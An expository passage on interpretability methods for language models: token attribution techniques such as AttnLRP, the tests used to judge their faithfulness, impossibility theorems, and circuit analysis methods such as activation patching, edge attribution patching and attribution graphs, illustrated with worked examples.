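AttnLRP, which ranked the subject of the verb better than ALTI-Logit did on Llama, shows how much a method's results can depend on the standard used to judge it. It is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the logit backwards through the network as "relevance", aiming to keep the total constant from layer to layer. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. Arras and colleagues note that early versions for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks, where relevance can pass through the nonlinear function unchanged.

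Attention is harder because it multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the values. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compare two solutions. The older CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values, much as value zeroing holds attention fixed. AttnLRP gives half to each. The half that goes to the weights then passes back through the softmax by the rule

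relevance of zᵢ = zᵢ × (Rᵢ − aᵢ × ΣRₖ)

where zᵢ is token i's matching score, aᵢ is its attention weight, and Rᵢ is the relevance of that weight. In the earlier example, "keys", "cabinet" and "the" had matching scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose only the weight of "keys" has any relevance, and it has 3. The score for "keys" then receives 2 × (3 − 0.67 × 3) = 1.98, and the score for "cabinet" receives 1 × (0 − 0.24 × 3) = −0.72. The rule counts against "cabinet" the attention it takes from "keys", an effect that value zeroing cannot measure.

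Under the equal split, an input's score depends on how the multiplications are grouped. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, and has a relevance of 24 to distribute. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. You et al. also found this dependence in small networks trained on handwritten digits, whose attention had no softmax. Ordinary attention has a softmax between its two products, so they can't be regrouped this way. The example therefore shows that the rule is arbitrary, but not how large the resulting errors are in real language models.

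You and colleagues then compared both methods with blank-out on BERT models that classify film reviews. CP-LRP agreed with blank-out better, although AttnLRP had done better in tests that insert or delete high-scoring tokens. Treating attention as constant, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and later layers. Blank-out lets attention shift, so it should favour AttnLRP, which follows the attention weights. AttnLRP probably did worse because it approximates the softmax by a straight line. When several matching scores are large and similar, that line can be nearly flat even though removing a token would change the output a lot.

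Several newer methods build on AttnLRP:

- *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds attribution to positional information, which it calls the missing ingredient in earlier versions.
- *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that an automatic differentiation library records, so it is not tied to one type of model.
- *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies an efficient version to forecasting models. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples, as a substitute for the average squared gradient.
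- *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes predictions to the model's components instead of its input tokens.

### Removing or keeping the top tokens

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests evaluate a method without comparing it with another. Comprehensiveness tests remove the top-scored tokens, while sufficiency tests keep only those tokens, and both measure how much the output changes. The two tests can give opposite results for the same scores. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough to make a review positive, removing the top word changes nothing, but keeping only that word preserves the prediction. With "not bad", removing either word changes the prediction, and neither word alone preserves it. A low result can therefore be due to the text rather than the method.

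Both tests also leave texts full of gaps, which the model may handle strangely. Zhao and Shan, who developed ReAGent, tried to soften this problem by masking words at random. Their sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, and their comprehensiveness test removes it with that probability. They measure the change in the next word's probabilities by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With D for this distance and D₀ for the distance when the whole input is blank, the results are

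sufficiency = 1 − D / D₀ (or 0 if this is negative)

comprehensiveness = D / D₀

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, found a flaw in this design. (The paper also goes by the title *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.) A method that gives every word a higher score keeps more words in one test and removes more in the other, which tends to raise both results. On film reviews from IMDb, with Llama 3.1 8B, the sufficiency results were:

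| Method | Words kept on average | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan propose. This happened because the random scores kept ten times as many words as value zeroing did.

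The correction makes all methods keep the same share of words on average. It raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method scores four words 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, and another scores them 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The second scores are the square roots of the first, so both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.02 words on average and the second keeps 1.6. With a target of 0.4, the correction takes the square root of the first scores and leaves the second unchanged, which makes the two sets identical. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives their averages over five datasets, with attention recomputed after masking.

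| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, sufficiency | Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness | Mistral 7B, sufficiency | Mistral 7B, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
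| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

All the methods beat random scores on sufficiency, but none dominates, and most are within about 0.02 of one another. On comprehensiveness, value zeroing, attention weights and ReAGent fall below random scores on Llama (0.766 for value zeroing against 0.779 for random scores). On Mistral, the gradient and gradient times input fall below random scores instead.

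Value zeroing does poorly on Llama only because of one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Comprehensiveness ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 on BoolQ, but from 0.29 to 0.81 on the other four datasets. A value above 1 means that removing part of the text changed the answer more than removing all of it, so the effect of removing all the text is a poor unit of measurement. Without BoolQ, value zeroing averages 0.57, slightly more than any other method, and random scores average 0.50. Grad-ELLM drops from first place to fourth, with 0.55.

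Grad-ELLM also had an advantage over the other methods. Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it combines for each dataset and model, using the same measures on which they then compared the methods. They ran the others mostly with Inseq's default settings.

The same paper includes a conventional deletion test on the three classification datasets, which measures how often the predicted label flips as the top-scored tokens are removed. Value zeroing came first on Llama, with 0.286 against 0.231 for random scores, and it beat random scores on BoolQ too. With the same model and the same attribution scores, value zeroing is therefore the best method in one removal test and worse than chance in another, so calling a method "more faithful" means little without naming the test.

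Testing a larger model doesn't seem to settle the comparison either. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, plain attention weights had the highest sufficiency (0.619) and nearly the highest comprehensiveness (0.416, against 0.420 for Grad-ELLM). Integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT all had lower comprehensiveness than random scores. In Huang and Chan's curves for short film-review sentences on the smaller Llama, the methods outperform random scores only when the target π is above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't determine whether this is because the model needs a lot of context for these tasks or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

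### Fixed and dynamic routing

When a test masks a word, the attention weights of all the other words can change. Huang and Chan call this dynamic routing, and they used it to produce the table above. Their alternative is fixed routing, in which the model reads the original text, saves its attention weights and reuses them for every masked version. Any change in the output then comes mainly from losing the masked words' content.

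Dynamic routing tests whether a word is necessary for the model's output, while fixed routing measures how much the word contributed to the output in the original run.

Value zeroing also holds attention fixed, so it should do better under fixed routing. It does on Llama, where its average comprehensiveness of 0.532 is the highest of all the methods, compared with 0.466 for random scores. Part of this reversal comes from BoolQ, where no result exceeds 1 under fixed routing, but value zeroing's lead over random scores also grows on the other four datasets, from 0.07 to 0.11. On Mistral, its average is only slightly higher than that of random scores (0.609 against 0.602).

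Several gradient methods consistently beat attention weights under fixed routing, even though fixed routing might seem to help attention weights the most. Huang and Chan conclude that some words receive a lot of attention but have little effect on the output, as the small value vectors of attention sinks would suggest.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues took a different approach and trained a model so that they would know which words decide its predictions. They added special tokens such as #0 and #1 to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, with a rule that sets the label regardless of what the text says. They used three rules:

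- Single token: #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have this meaning only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The altered examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two rules that need several tokens, one special token was also added to some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that the token alone would not predict the label.

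Two checks show that the models learned the rules. BERT and LSTM models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on test sets where every text contained a shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts could have predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. The researchers also tried texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, which makes the other words even less useful for predicting the new one. The results were very similar.

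A faithful method should rank the planted tokens highest. Bastings and colleagues measure precision, the share of the top places that planted tokens fill, and rank, how far down the list one has to go to find them all. If the two tokens of an ordered pair rank first and fourth, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 4. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic did very well for BERT. Details such as the baseline, or the choice between logits and probabilities, could change the results considerably.

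This test is probably the best available, because it doesn't require a choice of baseline to establish the right answer. But that answer holds only for a model someone has tampered with. A token that settles the label by itself is unusually easy to detect. Most predictions depend on many words whose effects overlap, so results on planted tokens may not carry over to them, just as results on bracket matching may not carry over to English. The test is more useful for ruling methods out, since a method that misses a token on which the whole prediction depends is hard to trust in subtler cases.

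### Influence that passes through the model's own reasoning

Every method that scores only the prompt has a problem with models that write out their reasoning. If a model adds two numbers from the prompt, writes down the sum and uses it in the answer, the answer may depend directly on the written sum and hardly at all on the original numbers. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call the usual practice row attribution. For each generated token of interest, it scores all earlier tokens, discards the scores of those the model generated, and adds up the prompt scores.

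Their method, CAGE, keeps those scores and follows them back. It can use any attribution method to score all the earlier text. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the others so that those for each generated token or sentence add up to 1. Then it multiplies the shares along every path from the answer to the prompt and adds up the paths. If A is the matrix of shares, the total influence is

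Y = A + A² + A³ + ... = A(I − A)⁻¹

The sum ends after a finite number of terms because no token can depend on a later one.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one sentence of reasoning and then an answer. The reasoning gets 0.9 of its score from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second. The answer gets 0.1 from the first, 0.3 from the second and 0.6 from the reasoning. Row attribution gives the prompt sentences 0.1 and 0.3, so the second looks three times as important as the first. CAGE gives the first 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

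Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five underlying attribution methods. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat row attribution in every comparison, by an average of 11% on long questions and a task of listing facts from the prompt, and 16% on arithmetic word problems. The gain varied a lot. When the underlying scores came from removing sentences one at a time, the area under the probability curve (lower is better) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on arithmetic fell from 0.285 to 0.221. For another method on the fact-listing task, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184.

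The paper's summary also reports average faithfulness gains of up to 40%, but that figure comes from a separate measure, which counts how many of the sentences needed to solve an arithmetic problem receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. This measure assumes that the model uses every sentence a person would need, and uses them about equally, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

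CAGE is essentially rollout applied across generated text instead of layers, and it makes the same assumption that shares multiply along a path. It also drops negative values, which represent evidence against an answer, because Walker and Ewetz found that they made the totals flip sign and grow out of control. They present CAGE as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

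In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model lists the second, third and fifth facts from a prompt, and CAGE is used to explain only the third and fifth. CAGE also assigns some credit to the second fact, which Walker and Ewetz interpret as the model keeping track of what it has already listed. They may be right, but the example doesn't establish it, because CAGE would assign the second fact some credit whenever the underlying method found any influence from the earlier output, whatever the reason.

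### What the impossibility theorems cover

The tests so far ask which method does best. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether certain methods can answer a common type of question at all: how would the output change if this feature changed a little? Their main theorem has five premises:

1. The user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide between two possible ways the model might behave as one feature varies near its actual value. For example, the output might rise or fall.
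2. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output on the baseline.
3. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.
4. The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.
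5. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in either way near the input and to follow a suitable function made of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are.

Under these premises, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. If the rates at which a rule correctly detects the two behaviours must hold for every model the premises allow, they cannot add up to more than 1. A coin flip already reaches that limit, with a rate of 0.5 for each.

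Completeness can require the same score for a feature in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in that feature. Suppose each model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first model returns its input, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output starts at 0, rises to 1.5 at an input of 0.5, and then falls to 1 at an input of 1. Both outputs differ from the baseline output by 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 in both cases. But increasing the input slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because adding functions of the other features doesn't change this feature's score.

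The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, and which gives the correct answer for small enough changes. It also doesn't cover LIME or blank-out, whose scores don't add up to the output difference, as the two-token games show. Rollout, attention flow and value zeroing fall outside the theorem too, because their scores don't add up to a change in the output. This isn't an advantage, since it means those scores have no fixed relation to the output.

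Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data with about ten features, but every method was close to guessing on images.

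None of these experiments used text, and the theorem fits text imperfectly because a word, unlike a number, can't increase by 5%. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. That would include the choice of a word from a vocabulary, but not whether a word is present or absent. For language, this probably means that a user can't use a score measured against a mask symbol to predict what would happen if "great" became "good".

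*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different result, which concerns strongly correlated features. When two features carry nearly the same information, one training run can produce a model that uses the first, while another produces an equally good model that uses the second. A single ranking of the features for both models must then be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied. This rules out a single correct ranking for a task, but not a faithful ranking for one particular model, which is what attribution for language models usually aims at.

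### What a user can infer from a high score

A high blank-out score establishes only that replacing the token with the chosen substitute in that text lowers the probability of that answer by the stated amount. A high score from integrated gradients or the Shapley value means that the method assigned the token a large share of the gap between the actual output and the baseline output. It doesn't show whether another wording would make the answer more or less likely. Rollout, flow and value-zeroing scores are computed without reference to the answer, so a high score can only suggest a token worth testing. A low score is even weaker evidence, because a second token with the same effect can hide the influence of the first.

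Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs to find out. Their general guarantee requires roughly 20,000 runs to tell with over 90% reliability whether ten features matter, if all one knows about the model is a limit on how fast its output can change. Questions about words often need far fewer runs. The developer with the four conflicting scores for "eastwood" could replace the name with other directors' names, in that sentence and a few dozen others, and see whether the predicted sentiment changes.

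## Token attribution and circuit analysis

Token attribution estimates which input tokens mattered for a prediction. Circuit analysis investigates which parts of the model turned those tokens into the prediction and what each part does. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. The components are usually attention heads and feed-forward networks.

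The best-known example in circuit research is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 100,000 such sentences. It assigned a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to that name being about 35 times as probable.

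### Scores for words, roles for heads

A contrastive attribution with "John" as the foil would give each word one score. "Mary" should score high, and so should the second "John", even though the model has to avoid that name. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that changing the second "John" to "Sally" makes the model find "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. But the scores wouldn't show how repeating a name makes the model avoid it.

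The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does offer an explanation. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and the main ones work in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was.
2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". They pass its information to the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
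3. Also at the last word, name mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The second "John" therefore affects the output mostly by redirecting attention. Methods that hold the attention weights fixed all the way to the output, such as DecompX and ALTI-Logit, probably underestimate its influence. Value zeroing could detect that the last position takes in information from the second "John", but not that this information favours "Mary".

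### Activation patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads with variants of activation patching, which tests a component by replacing its activation with the one it had on a different prompt. In the running example, a researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted prompt with "Sally" in place of the second "John", then reruns the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, that head was passing on information about the repeated name, directly or through later heads.

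Patching can also work in the opposite direction, by restoring an original activation in the corrupted run. The two directions can give opposite results when heads duplicate each other. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring one fully recovers the answer.

GPT-2 has such duplicates. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers call these other heads backup name movers and suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes them to form.

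Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate direct from indirect effects. The method changes a head's output along chosen paths and leaves its other paths alone. They started with direct paths to the output, which revealed the name movers. Then they looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards. They also found two heads that lower the probability of the name they attend to, perhaps to make the model less overconfident.

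### Blocking attention or removing a value

Attention knockout tests a connection between two positions by blocking it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how models recall facts, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". To stop position i from attending to position j, they set the matching score between them to minus infinity in every head of a layer, which makes that attention weight zero and raises the others.

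"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" measured how much the answer's probability changed when attention from the last position was blocked in several consecutive layers at a time (nine in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject, such as "Beats Music" in "Beats Music is owned by", lowered the probability by up to 60%, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The model apparently collects the relation ("is owned by") before it retrieves the matching fact about the subject.

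Value zeroing leaves the weights alone and removes the value vector. For one head, with attention weights α and value vectors v, the outputs at position i are

value zeroing: Σ_{k≠j} αᵢₖ vₖ

attention knockout: Σ_{k≠j} αᵢₖ vₖ / (1 − αᵢⱼ)

Within a single head, knockout differs from value zeroing only by the factor 1 / (1 − αᵢⱼ). This factor hardly matters for a token with a weight of 0.01, but for an attention sink with a weight of 0.9, knockout multiplies the rest of the head's output by ten.

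Suppose a name mover head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.6, the two occurrences of "John" a total of 0.2, and the other words a total of 0.2. Suppose also that a weight of 1 on a name would add 5 to that name's logit.

| Intervention on "Mary" | Weight on "Mary" | Weight on "John" | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Value zeroing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
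| Attention knockout | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Value zeroing measures what "Mary" contributed through this head. Knockout adds the effect of the attention that "Mary" had been keeping away from "John".

The two methods also differ in what they measure. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compares a single layer's output before and after zeroing, while Geva and colleagues measure the effect on the model's prediction. But knockout can miss indirect routes. Blocking the last position from attending to the first "John" would have little effect on the circuit, because the information about that name arrives through the second "John".

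### Estimating thousands of patches with gradients

Patching becomes expensive when researchers want to test connections as well as components. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections, or edges, in GPT-2 small, and each one needs its own run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

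|(e_corrupted − e_original) · ∂L/∂e|

where e is the activation that travels along the edge and L is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC, a much slower method that automates patching, at recovering the circuits people had found by hand. It evidently didn't need accurate estimates of the patching effects to do this, because its scores estimated them poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in those effects (R² = 0.27).

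Hanna and colleagues noticed that edge attribution patching (EAP) is almost the same calculation as gradient times input with a baseline, applied inside the model. It therefore has the same flaw and gives an edge a score of zero wherever the output has levelled off.

The remedy, EAP-IG, also comes from token attribution. It blends the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts in several proportions, averages the gradient over the blends and multiplies that average by the change in activation. Five blends were enough. The scores lose the completeness of ordinary integrated gradients, since internal activations don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do, but this matters little for choosing edges.

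### Faithful circuits and overlapping circuits

For circuits, faithfulness has a specific test. Hanna and colleagues keep the circuit's edges as they are, give every other edge its activation from the corrupted prompt, and check whether the model still does the task:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance, and b and b′ are the whole model's performance on the original and corrupted prompts. If the logit difference is 2.1 for the circuit, 3.5 for the whole model on the original prompt and 0 for the whole model on the corrupted prompt, faithfulness is 0.6.

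They compared the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, with prompts like "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the word embeddings to the first feed-forward network, which EAP-IG found. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task when both used the task's own measure of performance, but it did not always match real patching. On the Mary-and-John task, the faithfulness of both gradient methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

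EAP's failure on agreement shows why overlap with a known circuit is a poor test. Overlap counts every shared component equally, but losing one essential edge can disable a circuit that is otherwise nearly right. The known circuit is also only what researchers found, so overlap is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether circuits with similar components can do each other's tasks. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), but mainly because of pairs of circuits that shared almost nothing or almost everything. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had an overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical components. This single figure could not predict both the category circuit's faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals and the capitals circuit's faithfulness of only 0.2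 on categories.

### Contextual decomposition and information flow routes

Several methods first designed to score tokens can also score components. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapt contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues built for LSTMs and Jumelet and colleagues generalised. In the adapted method, β tracks the contribution of an attention head instead of a phrase, and γ is still the rest. Initially, β is the head's output minus its average output, and γ is that average.

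The method carries both parts forward to later heads or to the prediction. In an attention layer, it calculates

β_weights = softmax(β_query · β_key / √d)

β_output = β_weights × β_value

and assigns everything else to γ. This lets it follow a head's influence on the queries and keys, which DecompX cannot do.

However, the equations can assign too little of an earlier head's effect to β. Suppose the earlier head affects only the value vector at "Mary". All the β matching scores are then zero, so the softmax spreads the weight evenly over the prompt's 14 tokens. Even if a name mover really gives "Mary" a weight of 0.6, β receives only 0.07 of the earlier head's effect, and the rest goes to γ. Hsu and colleagues are right that their equations involve no approximation, in the sense that β and γ always add up to the true state, but the division between them can still be inaccurate.

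To find a circuit, the method selects the heads with the largest β relative to γ at the output, removes those that don't help, and repeats the search from the heads that remain. This takes seconds, while ACDC often takes hours. The circuits agreed closely with hand-made ones on three tasks (an average of 97%, where chance is 50%), but this is another measure of overlap, and the faithfulness results are more informative. The method matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP needed, although hand-made circuits of the same size did better than both.

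Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use ALTI's scores to trace a prediction backwards from the vector that produces it. At each step they keep only the edges whose vectors most resemble the sum they feed into, for example those scoring above 4% of the total. This needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. Processing fifty Mary-and-John sentences took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

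The routes contained the heads that Wang and colleagues had found and others that are active in almost any sentence, such as heads that attend to the previous word. Subtracting the results for sentences with three different names removed most of these general-purpose heads. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method alongside path patching to compare languages, also found that the method tends to produce larger and more generic circuits. The method treats attention weights as constants, so it can show that the name movers carry "Mary" to the output but not why they attend to that name.

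### Reading intermediate layers with DecoderLens

*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to see what answer an encoder-decoder model has reached by a given encoder layer, which a list of heads doesn't show. Without extra training, the method gives the decoder the output of an intermediate encoder layer instead of the last one, and the decoder generates a full answer from it.

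Asked for the capital of Colombia, the decoder of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 repeated the question when given the output of layer 8 of 24. It answered "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá" from layer 12, "Buenos Aires" from layer 19, and "bogota" from the last layer. For normally capitalised questions, some intermediate layers gave more accurate answers than the last one in all three model sizes tested.

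They also trained small models to find values that make a logical formula true. For a formula requiring exactly one of "not a" and "not d", the answer from the third of six encoder layers made both a and d false, apparently because each appeared with a "not". The fourth layer corrected this. A circuit analyst could use such a result to decide which layers to patch, but it doesn't identify the component responsible. Wrong answers from early layers are also hard to interpret, since the decoder wasn't trained on those layers' outputs and wrote correctly formatted answers even when given random noise.

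### Scoring tokens and components together

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP) scores tokens and components in the same backward pass. It starts with the output vector for the predicted word, "Mary" in the example, and carries it backwards through the layers. This gives each position a target vector, which shows the direction that would raise the logit of "Mary". A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the target, and a head's score is the dot product of its output with the target. In each attention layer, half the signal passes back through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys.

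The paper tests both kinds of score on Llama-3.1-8B by removing the top-scored tokens or components, or by keeping only these. Each figure below is the average probability of the right answer when only the top-scored parts remain, minus the average when they are removed, as a percentage of the original probability. A figure can exceed 100 if the other parts had been lowering the probability of the right answer.

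| Method | Tokens, factual prompts | Components, factual prompts | Components, Mary and John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | −4.3 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Attribution patching | – | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads ranked by size of activation | – | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 123.5 | 86.9 |

Information flow routes did worse than random scores on tokens but much better than random on components, so doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. LTP did well on both, although ranking heads by the size of their activations gave a higher total on the Mary-and-John task, contrary to the paper's text. The test replaces removed parts with zeros, which models don't normally encounter, so the paper also compares LTP with real activation patching on 200 Mary-and-John sentences. Across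 all 1,024 heads, LTP's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the patching effects, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads.

Token scores were most accurate when 50% to 70% of the signal passed through the values and similar content paths, while component scores were most accurate at about 20%. The lower percentage for components makes sense if many of them matter because they steer attention or switch other computations on and off. The published results use 50% for both as a compromise.

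### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses smaller units than attention heads. It trains a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a model's feed-forward networks using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Most of these features are inactive on any given prompt. A replacement model then uses the transcoder in place of the feed-forward networks.

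For a single prompt, the method fixes the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the original run. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear, so effects along different paths add up. The resulting attribution graph connects input tokens, features, output logits and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, calculates such graphs and lets users change a feature's value to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

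These graphs include input tokens, so chaining the effects along their paths, as rollout does, could also give each token a score. Unlike rollout's scores, these scores could be negative and would apply to a particular answer.

But freezing attention leaves out most of what is interesting in the "Mary" and "John" example. The graph could show "Mary" reaching the output, but it would not show how the model turned attention away from "John".

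*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention weights. If a query and a key are each sums of contributions from features, their matching score is a sum over pairs of features. Suppose the query at the last word contains the features "find a name" and "avoid John". The pair "find a name" and "is a name" might add 4 to each name's score, while the pair "avoid John" and "is John" subtracts 3 from the score of "John". "Mary" then scores 4 and "John" 1, so "Mary" receives about 20 times as much attention (e³ ≈ 20).

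Two further papers attempted this without a replacement model for the whole network. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses statistics of queries and keys to find a few interpretable directions in which they match. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) uses a single forward pass to find which earlier components produced the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. Both could help explain why a token received attention, which value zeroing and most vector-based scores do not explain.

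### How much a circuit explains

Critics object that a circuit depends on what replaces the parts outside it. Wang and colleagues use averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary Mary-and-John sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the circuit needs to detect. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile, using the example of a model that completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The usual corrupted prompt changes the first year to end in 01. In their scores, the heads that compare numbers seemed equally important for both prompts, and stood out only when the corrupted year ended in 00.

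I would put it differently: the corrupted prompt is part of the question, just as the foil is in contrastive attribution.

A head can help the model choose any plausible later year without helping it distinguish 1741 from 1701. Researchers should state which contrast they used and try more than one.

Different interventions can also lead to different conclusions about where a model stores facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that restoring the output of early attention layers in Qwen models recovered much of the right answer's probability, but cutting off the same layers made little difference. They argue that the results differed because the cutting method did not fully suppress attention, and a stricter knockout supported the importance of those layers. Redundancy in the model could also explain the difference.

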